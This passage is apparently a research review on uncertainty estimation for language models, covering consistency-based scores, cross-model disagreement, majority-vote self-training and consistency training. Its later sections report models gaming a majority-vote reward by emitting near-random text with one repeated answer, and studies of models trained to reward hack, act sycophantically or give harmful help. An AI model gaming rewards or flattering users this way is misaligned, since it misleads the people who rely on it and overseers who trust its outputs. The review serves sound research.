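Here "confident" means that the entropy is low enough that one meaning must have a probability of at least γ. With γ at 0.95 and the model confident on half the questions, an average loss of 0.3 means that at most 0.3 / (3.0 × 0.5) = 20% of its confident answers are wrong. If the average loss is 1.5, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Agreement is therefore good evidence only on the kinds of questions that the model usually gets right.

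Using token probabilities instead of samples doesn't avoid the problem. Chen and colleagues don't class token entropy and perplexity as clustering, but they also criticize these single-answer scores because nothing outside the model checks the result. The AUROC of 0.56 that Tan and colleagues found for stable errors supports this criticism. Chen and colleagues recommend methods that use outside evidence, such as classifiers trained on labelled answers and checks of individual facts against search results or databases. The trained probe's AUROC of 0.81 is some evidence for this recommendation.

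### Uniform answers after preference tuning

Preference tuning trains a model to produce the kinds of answers that people or other models rate highly. Liu argues that it also makes a model's samples too alike for consistency-based measures to work. The main evidence is the single-group rate, the share of questions on which all ten samples are grouped as having the same meaning. The 40% mentioned earlier is the rate for a post-trained Qwen3 14B model on the 790 questions of TruthfulQA.

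On these questions, semantic entropy is zero for every answer, right or wrong, so its AUROC is 0.5 by construction. Mean token entropy can still vary, and its AUROC on them was 0.603, slightly better than chance.

Liu then compared models on the first 200 questions.

| Model | Single-group rate | Average groups in ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 28.5% | 3.58 |
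| Llama 3.2 3B, post-trained | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Zephyr 7B, post-trained | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Tulu 3 8B, post-trained | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The gap between the two Qwen models is large, but the other post-trained models are much closer to the base model. An operator would therefore have to measure whether a particular post-trained model has this problem.

The rates also depend heavily on how Liu grouped the answers. For the main results, Liu grouped them by shared pairs of letters, which measures wording more than meaning. On the 200 questions where this method gave 28.5% for Qwen, grouping with each of three entailment models gave 6% to 9%. Grouping by embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, raised the rate on the full set from 40% to 79%. But in a test on Mistral, whose rate in the table is 1.0%, grouping by embeddings put all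 ten samples in one group for 78% of questions, so it probably merges answers that differ in meaning.

Short answers raise the rate too. Liu's main tests stopped each answer after 40 tokens. In a test on 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens lowered the rate from 32% to 8%. Base models may also word their answers more freely, so comparing answers by letter pairs could exaggerate the difference between base and post-trained models. Comparing the two Qwen models' answers with an entailment model would help show whether this happens.

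Liu attributes the uniformity mainly to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but the evidence for this is weak. For Zephyr, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group was 0% in the base model, 1.5% after training on example answers and 4.0% after DPO, so DPO added five questions out of 200. The average number of groups fell by about as much after training on example answers as it did after DPO. For Tulu 3, the number of groups rose slightly after DPO and a further round of reinforcement learning.

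Other work provides stronger evidence that the problem exists than that Liu's explanation of it is correct. Tan and colleagues' results for stable errors show the same pattern. Ding suggests that post-training may explain GPT-4.1's high agreement but doesn't identify the cause. Neither study compares a base model with its post-trained version.

### Questions with several good answers

*Why Don't You Know?* built its matched questions from questions with several correct answers. One had asked for the two main factions in the English Civil War, and the researchers changed it to ask for either one. They then rewrote each question so that only one answer fitted, and removed key details to make an ambiguous version. People checked and edited every question.

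The table gives PRR averaged over five post-trained models. In the last column, half the questions are clear and half are ambiguous.

| Score | One correct answer | Several correct answers | Clear and ambiguous questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Average dissimilarity | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 |
| Laplacian score | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
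| CoCoA with sequence probability | 0.596 | 0.422 | 0.447 |
| CoCoA with mean token entropy | 0.605 | 0.413 | 0.453 |

The scores generally did worse on questions with several correct answers, although for Qwen 2.5 14B, 7 of the 16 scores in the study did slightly better on them than on questions with one. If a model knows four equally good answers and gives each a probability of 0.25, each has a negative log-probability of 1.39 and an average dissimilarity of 0.75. A model guessing among four equally likely dates gets the same numbers.

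Tomov and colleagues prove that no score computed only from a model's distribution over answers can reliably distinguish the model's uncertainty from a question having several correct answers. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. This distribution is exactly right if both answers are correct and equally common, but if only one is correct, it reflects the model's uncertainty about which. Any score computed from the distribution is the same in both cases.

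Tomov and colleagues also tested existing methods on questions with several correct answers, after estimating how common each answer is. For the components of the fire triangle, they counted how often each appears with the topic in a body of text, which gave 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. The methods did little better than chance on these questions. But the researchers measured error by how far the model's distribution over answers departs from these frequencies, so a model that always answered "oxygen" would have a very large error even though it was always right. Their result is therefore less relevant to a user who needs only one correct answer.

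Ambiguous questions can also produce misleading agreement. In *Why Don't You Know?*, the models almost never asked what the user meant. They picked one interpretation and answered with less apparent uncertainty than when they got a clear question wrong. Someone who asks "Who won the final?" may get the same team in every sample, though the system should have asked which final. The researchers counted any direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, so this part of the test measures whether a score can identify questions that need clarification.

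### Comparing different models

A mistake that one model always makes may not appear in another model's answers. In MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Kimia Hamidieh gives the example of asking ChatGPT a question several times, then asking Claude or Gemini. If ChatGPT always gives the same answer but the others give a different one, the disagreement is a reason to doubt ChatGPT's answer.

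Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a score:

self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the target model's own answers

cross-model term = average similarity among the target's own answers − average similarity between the target's answers and other models' answers

total uncertainty = self-disagreement + cross-model term

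Suppose the target model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, so its self-disagreement is 0. If three of four other models say Canberra and one says Sydney, the target's average similarity to them is 0.25, so the cross-model term and total uncertainty are both 0.75. The two terms are meant to represent different kinds of uncertainty, but the target's similarity to itself cancels out when they are added, so total uncertainty is the average dissimilarity between the target's answers and the other models' answers.

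The experiments covered five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company, on ten datasets. Both measures used ten answers, with two from each of the five models for total uncertainty and all ten from the target model for self-disagreement. Total uncertainty had the higher average AUROC on every dataset. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

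Even among the 5% of answers with the lowest self-disagreement, where the method was most needed, the cross-model term was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

The gains were smaller when the system rejected only the most uncertain fifth of answers. Accuracy on the rest rose from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA and from 69.0% to 70.2% on TriviaQA, but fell from 75.0% to 73.0% on TruthfulQA. Running five models is also less convenient than sampling one, because an operator has to keep them all available and each has to process the prompt separately.

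Some of the benefit probably comes from knowledge stored in the other models. When Hamidieh and colleagues compared Mistral 7B with only one other model on TriviaQA, the improvement was larger if that model was bigger and more capable. An operator with access to a better model could often use its answer instead.

Comparing answers from different models doesn't help when a question has several good answers, because the models may disagree while all being right. The cross-model term did badly on news summaries for this reason. It worked best on datasets where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly.

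The method also fails when models share a mistake, and the evidence on how often they do is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantial agreement between models even when both are wrong, with more accurate models agreeing more. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Ding also found that GPT and Claude models, at least the smaller ones, chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain.

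Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a stable error. However, the two figures measure different things, because the 9.6% includes questions that the larger model got right, while the 99.87% covers only questions that both models got wrong. Two models are also more likely to make the same mistake on a multiple-choice test, where there are few wrong options, than on an open question.

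A second model can also read the answer instead of writing its own. Tan and colleagues fed each answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations and combined it with the original probe. For stable errors, average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on the other. In one test with answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone reached 0.874, compared with 0.879 for the combination. Such a probe needs only the text of the answer, so it could also check answers from a commercial service that hides token probabilities.

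### Consequences for CoCoA

CoCoA's product is zero when all the samples agree, so token probabilities have no effect on it when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. In those cases, token probabilities are the only evidence of error CoCoA has left, even if that evidence is weak.

The product will seldom be exactly zero, because CoCoA's usual similarity model gives graded scores, but small differences in similarity can then change the CoCoA score a lot. If one answer has an average similarity of 0.98 to its samples and another has 0.94, their dissimilarities are 0.02 and 0.06. For the same token probabilities, the second answer's CoCoA score is three times as high, though the difference in similarity may come only from wording.

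Adding the terms instead of multiplying them would preserve the information from token probabilities when all the samples agree. Suppose two answers have average negative log-probabilities per token of 0.05 and 0.60, and for each, all the samples agree. The product is 0 for both, while the sum is 0.05 for the first and 0.60 for the second. Vashurin and colleagues found that adding worked about as well as multiplying when they used this per-token average. But they tested base models, whose samples rarely all agreed in Liu's experiments, so their results may understate the advantage of adding for post-trained models.

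CoCoA's gain over sequence probability was much smaller on the post-trained models in *Why Don't You Know?* than in the main CoCoA experiments. The gain in PRR was 0.016 on questions with one correct answer and 0.005 on questions with several, compared with about 0.06 in the main experiments. The questions also differed, so post-training may not be the reason. Multiplying the two terms makes the problem worse when a question has several correct answers, because both terms rise. In the example with four equally good answers, the CoCoA score is 1.39 × 0.75 = 1.04, although the model knows all four.

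An operator could also measure dissimilarity against other models' answers instead of the model's own samples. In the Sydney example, this would raise the dissimilarity term from 0 to 0.75, so the token probabilities would affect the uncertainty estimate again. Hamidieh and colleagues leave combining their method with token probabilities to future work. The combined estimate would still miss mistakes that all the models share and raise the uncertainty of a correct answer when the other models gave different correct ones.

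## Does training a model for consistency make it rigid?

Consistency training adjusts a model's weights so that its samples, its answers to different prompts or its internal states agree more often. Computing CoCoA or semantic entropy leaves the weights unchanged, so objections to the training aren't objections to measuring consistency, though the training can make the measurements less useful afterwards.

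Training a model for consistency could make it rigid in three ways. The model can lose variety, so that it gives one answer where it used to give several. It can fail to revise an answer when a user offers good evidence against it. Or training can entrench a trait the model already had, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. The evidence for lost variety is strong. Entrenchment has happened in experiments, but it depends on the trait and the model. The main studies of lost variety and entrenchment didn't test for failure to revise.

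### Rewarding the majority answer

In reinforcement learning, a program gives each of a model's responses a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The reward usually depends on a known correct answer. A majority-vote reward uses the model's own most common answer instead. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used a version in which each round has four steps:

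1. The model writes 32 responses to each of 16 questions.
2. The program finds the most common final answer to each question.
3. Every response with that final answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. The program updates the weights to make the rewarded responses more likely, and the next round starts with the changed model.

Suppose 18 of the 32 responses to a math problem give 12 as the answer, ten give 15 and four give other numbers. Training rewards the 18 responses that answered 12. If the right answer is 15, this makes the ten correct responses less likely.

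He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. If the majority answer has probability p, a complete update changes it to:

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here β controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to the old one. With β at 1, a probability of 0.4 rises to 0.64 after one update, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three.

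Real training takes a smaller step each round. He et al. state a theorem that p still approaches 1 if the majority answer never changes and every step raises its probability. Those assumptions aren't quite enough, because a probability can rise at every step and still level off below 1. If p does approach 1, the model ends up always giving the answer that won the first vote, right or wrong. In the theorem, different ways of reaching that answer keep their relative probabilities, so the model loses variety in its answers but not necessarily in its reasoning or wording.

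### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of math problems without the correct answers, then tested it on competition problems from outside those sets. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. When trained on two of the sets, it did about as well as a model trained with the correct answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 rounds of training and then collapsed.

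The collapsed model wrote nearly random text and then gave the same final answer to almost every question. This strategy maximizes the reward, because if every response ends in the same number, every vote is unanimous and every response gets a 1. The average reward rose sharply at the same time as accuracy fell.

He et al. found the same rise and fall with five different rewards, using a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B. Three of the rewards correspond to uncertainty scores described earlier.

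| What the reward favors | How the model failed |
|---|---|
| The majority answer | Slow decline |
| Next-token distributions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| High sequence probability | Very short responses |
| Low perplexity | Repetitive text |
| Low mean token entropy | Repetitive text |

Rewarding the model for these scores let their biases change how it wrote. Sequence probability falls with every extra token, so the model learned to write less. Repeated text is easy to predict, so repetition lowers both perplexity and token entropy. When a program only measures these scores, the same biases distort the ranking of answers but don't change the answers themselves.

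He and colleagues tried many training settings, and nearly all of them eventually made the model worse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 rounds. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 rounds, and those that lasted longer tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers.

Over 600 rounds of training, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but did see it with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few problems soon settles on one answer to each, after which the reward stops changing it. In their explanation, a model trained on a large set keeps meeting new problems, and giving them all the same answer becomes an easy way to earn the reward.

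This makes the method better suited to test-time training, in which a model trains on the same unlabelled questions it has to answer. After Shafayat and colleagues trained their model on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 math competition, it gave the same answer each time to nearly every problem but stayed accurate. A model can therefore lose variety in its answers without losing accuracy.

Shafayat and colleagues also tested three ways to avoid collapse on DAPO. The first was to hold out 1% of the problems with their correct answers and stop training when accuracy on them peaked. The second was to take all the majority votes from the original model before training began, so that the model couldn't increase its reward by making its later votes agree. This made training more stable, with about the same accuracy. The third was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed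 the collapse and let accuracy keep improving over three passes through the data. The researchers could identify the easy problems without knowing the answers by choosing those with the largest majorities.

### Correct answers that lose the vote

Taking more samples doesn't help if the model's most probable answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for questions with two possible answers. If the correct answer has a probability p below 0.5 and the program takes m samples, then:

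chance that the vote is wrong ≥ 1 − exp(−2m × (0.5 − p)²)

If each response has a 0.4 probability of being correct and all wrong responses give the same answer, the majority vote is wrong with a probability of at least 0.72 for 64 samples and 0.99 for 256. (The proof assumes an odd number of samples to avoid ties, but 65 and 257 give almost the same values.) The actual probability of error with 65 samples is about 0.95. A single response would be wrong only 60% of the time, so rewarding the majority answer is less accurate than rewarding a random response. If the wrong responses were instead split evenly between two answers, at 0.3 each, the correct answer would usually win.

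Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems through majority-vote training. Across three models and two benchmarks, accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, while the models learned to solve only 0.7% that they could not solve before. Accuracy fell on more problems for weaker models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, it fell on 53.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, 13.8% for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.8% for Qwen3 4B.

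On the problems where Llama got worse or was always wrong, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time early in training. By the last third of training, the correct answer almost never won, and Llama rarely recovered on problems where it had started to get worse.

The comparison between 21.6% and 0.7% makes the training look more harmful than it was, because a problem counts as learned only if the model went from failing to solving it. Going from solving a problem most of the time to always solving it doesn't count. Llama's overall accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, although it got worse on 53.8% of the problems. If these figures come from the same run, solving the other 46.2% every time wouldn't be enough to reach 52.1%, so the model must still have sometimes solved some of the problems on which it got worse, even though the correct answers had lost the vote.

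Lin, Kuai and colleagues use the flip rate, or how often the majority answer changes from one round to the next, as a warning sign. It rises while answers are competing and falls when one takes over. Their method, TTRL-Guard, reduces the reward while the vote is unstable and gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips many updates on problems where one answer has won after competing with others. For Llama, the method cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

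### How much accuracy improves

Majority-vote training often works well despite these problems. The table gives Lin, Kuai and colleagues' results, averaged over four sets of math problems.

| Model | Before training | Majority-vote reward | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% |

Wang and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks and reported accuracy at the end of training, not at its peak. With majority-vote rewards, accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations and fell in four, and training collapsed in the other three. Training was much less reliable with a reward for low entropy, collapsing in 11 of the 30.

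Two of the majority-vote collapses happened on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, so a small set doesn't always prevent collapse. Both models had scored below 1% on these problems before training, which left very few correct responses to reward.

Some of the gains can't come from learning the right answers. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was wrong. Nearly all the rewards went to wrong answers, but accuracy on other problems still rose. They cite an earlier explanation that models improve at first by learning to present answers in the required format. That could explain part of Qwen3 4B's jump from 19% to 58%.

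Graded rewards can make better use of the same samples. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) combines agreement with token probabilities, much as CoCoA does, but uses the result for training. It links responses that share a final answer. A link is stronger if the two responses use similar reasoning and the model gave their tokens high average log-probabilities. It then looks for the group with the strongest mutual links and gives each response a reward from 0 to 1 based on its links with that group.

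A correct minority of responses can win. If eight responses are correct and 24 share the same wrong answer, and only the similarity of their reasoning counts, links between the correct responses must be 23/7, or about 3.3, times as strong as links between the wrong ones. Mehrish and Vascon also found that correct responses tended to have higher token probabilities. Including the gap they observed lowers the required ratio to about 0.95, so the correct group can win even if its reasoning is no more uniform than the wrong group's. But if the model is more confident in its wrong answers, the same calculation works against the correct group.

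CoRE raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 percentage points across 42 combinations of model and test, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. It did better than voting in 27 of the combinations and worse in 13. In the three cases where the researchers compared training speed, CoRE reached the final accuracy of majority voting in 54% to 70% fewer steps.

The 1.3-point difference between the methods is more trustworthy than the gains of over 20 points, because the accuracy figures from before training are inconsistent. Qwen3 8B reportedly started at 82.3% on MATH-500, but at only 57.7% and 45.0% on the two hardest levels, which contain just over half of the problems. Even if the model had solved every easier problem, its overall accuracy would have been only about 74%. Some of the starting figures must therefore come from different test conditions.

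### Agreement as an uncertainty score after training

Training a model to give consistent answers makes agreement among its samples a worse guide to accuracy. In the earlier example, the model answered 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and agreement had an AUROC of 0.83. Suppose majority-vote training raises the model's accuracy to 75% but also makes all its samples agree on every question. Agreement then can't distinguish the 250 wrong answers from the 750 right ones, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

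Average dissimilarity, semantic entropy and CoCoA would be zero for every question. Token probabilities might not help much either. In the limit described by He and colleagues, differences in sequence probability would reflect only how the model reaches and words its one answer. This uniformity resembles what Liu found in some models after ordinary preference tuning, but here the model is rewarded for it directly.

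Shafayat and colleagues' test on AIME 2024 suggests that this can happen without accuracy collapsing, since the model gave a single answer to nearly every problem. But neither they nor He and colleagues measured the AUROC of uncertainty scores before and after training, so it isn't clear how much a shorter period of training would reduce the AUROC.

An operator could keep a copy of the original model and compare the trained model's answer with samples from the original, since disagreement among those samples could still be measured. This method is untested, and it would miss any mistake that the original model made in every sample.

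### Training for the same response to different prompts

Another form of consistency training uses pairs of prompts. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) is meant to stop irrelevant details from changing a model's answer. For example, a neutral prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7, and a second prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is 14. The model answers the neutral prompt, and training makes it more likely to give the same response to the second. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model's internal activations on the second prompt to match those on the first.

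Neither method checks whether the response to the neutral prompt is good. Training on a good response should make the model less sycophantic, meaning less likely to agree with users who are wrong, but training on a bad response teaches the model to give it to more prompts.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens to models that already have a fault. They started with seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and trained 108 versions to have one of four faults:

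- **Reward hacking** means exploiting flaws in a test, for example by writing code that passes the listed checks without solving the problem.
- **Emergent misalignment** is broadly harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as risky financial advice.
- **Spurious correlation** means relying on a misleading clue, such as using the word "ambiance" to predict a restaurant's rating.
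- **Sycophancy** here means confirming a user's wrong answer to a math problem.

The researchers then applied BCT, ACT or one of five methods that train a model on its own answers after it has selected, revised or scored them. They compared how often each fault appeared before and after training. The table gives the share of runs in which the fault became less common. The last two columns give the average change in percentage points for ACT and BCT.

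| Fault | Runs in which it fell | Average change, ACT | Average change, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Consistency training therefore reduced two of the faults more often than not, but usually didn't reduce sycophancy. The paper reports 602 runs in total, but its counts for the four faults add up to 682. The difference seems to come from ACT and BCT. The total includes 80 runs for them, but the results list 20 runs for each of eight combinations, or 160.

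The statistical tests treat these runs as independent, but many of them used the same model and differed only in the random seed, so the evidence is weaker than the number of runs suggests. The effects for ACT and BCT on reward hacking are still large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

The results for sycophancy seem to contradict Irpan and colleagues (2025), who introduced ACT and found that consistency training reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the models' starting points. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, which usually gave good responses to the neutral prompts. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, often in their responses to neutral prompts too. In both cases, training made the model's existing responses to neutral prompts more common.

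Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions. The risk may therefore be greatest for developers who apply consistency training to a base model before teaching it to follow instructions.

### How much of the effect comes from consistency?

Africa and Mani also ran a control that trained models on their own greedy answers, with one answer per prompt and no selection or scoring. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment fell in 80%, similar to the results with consistency training. Much of the improvement may therefore come from retraining a model on its own answers, even without selecting for consistency.

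Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points in the control, but rose by 4.2 points when the model selected its most probable answer from three and by 7.8 points when it revised a draft. Africa and Mani conclude that selecting or revising answers causes the increase. The evidence is limited, because only one of the five methods that train on the model's own answers differed from the control by a statistically significant amount.

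Their theory also gives only partial support. A program that picks the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common when high-scoring answers are more likely to have it. In the experiments, the chance of a fault usually varied by less than ten percentage points between low and high scores, so selection should have had little effect.

Another control used a separate model to choose the best answers, without measuring consistency. It also reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy. This suggests that other ways of choosing answers may increase sycophancy too.

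Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens stable habits and weakens unstable ones. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while the reward-hacking answers varied widely. To measure this variation, they compared the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model with those of a 70-billion-parameter model and found a difference about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This comparison measures how much two models differ from each other, but the theory is about how much one model's answers vary when the prompt or sample changes.

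In a separate test, the researchers measured how far the models helped with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 afterwards, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. The starting scores may have been very low partly because the models gave useless answers instead of refusing. Even so, a developer who tested these models for safety only before consistency training would have missed the change.

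### The case for training on consistency

In *It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*, a position paper presented at the ICML conference, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should use more consistency training. They report no new experiments. They begin from the premise that standard training judges each response separately, although some faults are visible only when responses are compared. For example, a model might tell one user that the food additive MSG is safe and another that it is harmful, because each user suggested that answer. Each response may look reasonable on its own.

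Their proposal is to score related responses together. A developer defines a relation R between prompts and a relation S that should then hold between the responses:

consistency = 0 if S holds whenever R does, and −1 otherwise

For sycophancy, R could hold when two prompts ask the same question but express different opinions, and S when the responses mean the same thing. A developer can add the consistency score to an ordinary training objective, use it as a reward, or train the model on selected consistent responses.

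Consistency in this sense can require a model to change its answers. Suppose a model learns that a bridge opened in 1912, not 1921. Its answer to whether the bridge was open in 1915 should change from no to yes. Pres, Li and colleagues would count the model as inconsistent if it accepted the new date but still said the bridge wasn't open in 1915. Training for this kind of consistency could make a model better at revising its answers, because it requires one correction to carry over to every related question.

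They treat the calibration of a model's stated confidence as another form of consistency. Checking calibration requires the correct answers, so a model can't earn a high score just by repeating itself, as it can with majority-vote rewards, which compare its answers only with each other.

Pres, Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy a consistency rule in useless ways, for example by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend combining consistency with rewards for helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far training can move the model from its starting point. They also accept that a model can consistently follow an unsafe policy, the kind of problem Africa and Mani studied. The two papers are compatible, since Pres, Li and colleagues argue for choosing the right relations between responses, while Africa and Mani show what can happen when training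 uses a model's own faulty responses as the standard.

### Accepting a valid correction

A test for harmful rigidity has to distinguish resistance to pressure from refusal to learn. It should measure whether a model keeps a correct answer when a user disagrees without a good reason, and whether it changes a wrong answer when the user gives a valid correction, because measuring only one can be misleading.

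| Model | Keeps right answers under pressure | Accepts valid corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 100% | 0% |
| Always gives way to the user | 0% | 100% |
| Ideal | 100% | 100% |

In Africa and Mani's sycophancy test, users gave only wrong answers, so a model that rejected everything users said would have had a perfect score. Their results therefore can't show whether consistency training made the models less willing to accept valid corrections. The studies of majority-vote rewards show that wrong answers can become fixed during training, but they don't answer this question either, because they didn't give the trained models evidence against those answers. Pres, Li and colleagues say it is still an open question when consistency training causes harmful rigidity.

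The choice of prompt pairs probably matters a lot. If the second prompt adds only an unsupported opinion, the model should give the same response to both. If it adds a correct calculation or a new document, training for the same response teaches the model to ignore evidence.

One of Africa and Mani's examples comes close to this. The neutral prompt asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the second prompt adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. The researchers included this detail because it could lead the model to give reckless advice, and a good adviser might still recommend keeping the fund safe. But a user's attitude to risk is relevant to financial advice, and a model trained to give exactly the same response to both prompts might stop taking it into account.

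A developer could check this by running both halves of the test before and after consistency training. The user's messages should be equally forceful in both halves, so that only the quality of the evidence differs. If the model kept more of its right answers under pressure and accepted as many valid corrections as before, the training would have made it more reliable. If it kept more right answers but accepted fewer valid corrections, at least some of the apparent improvement would be rigidity.
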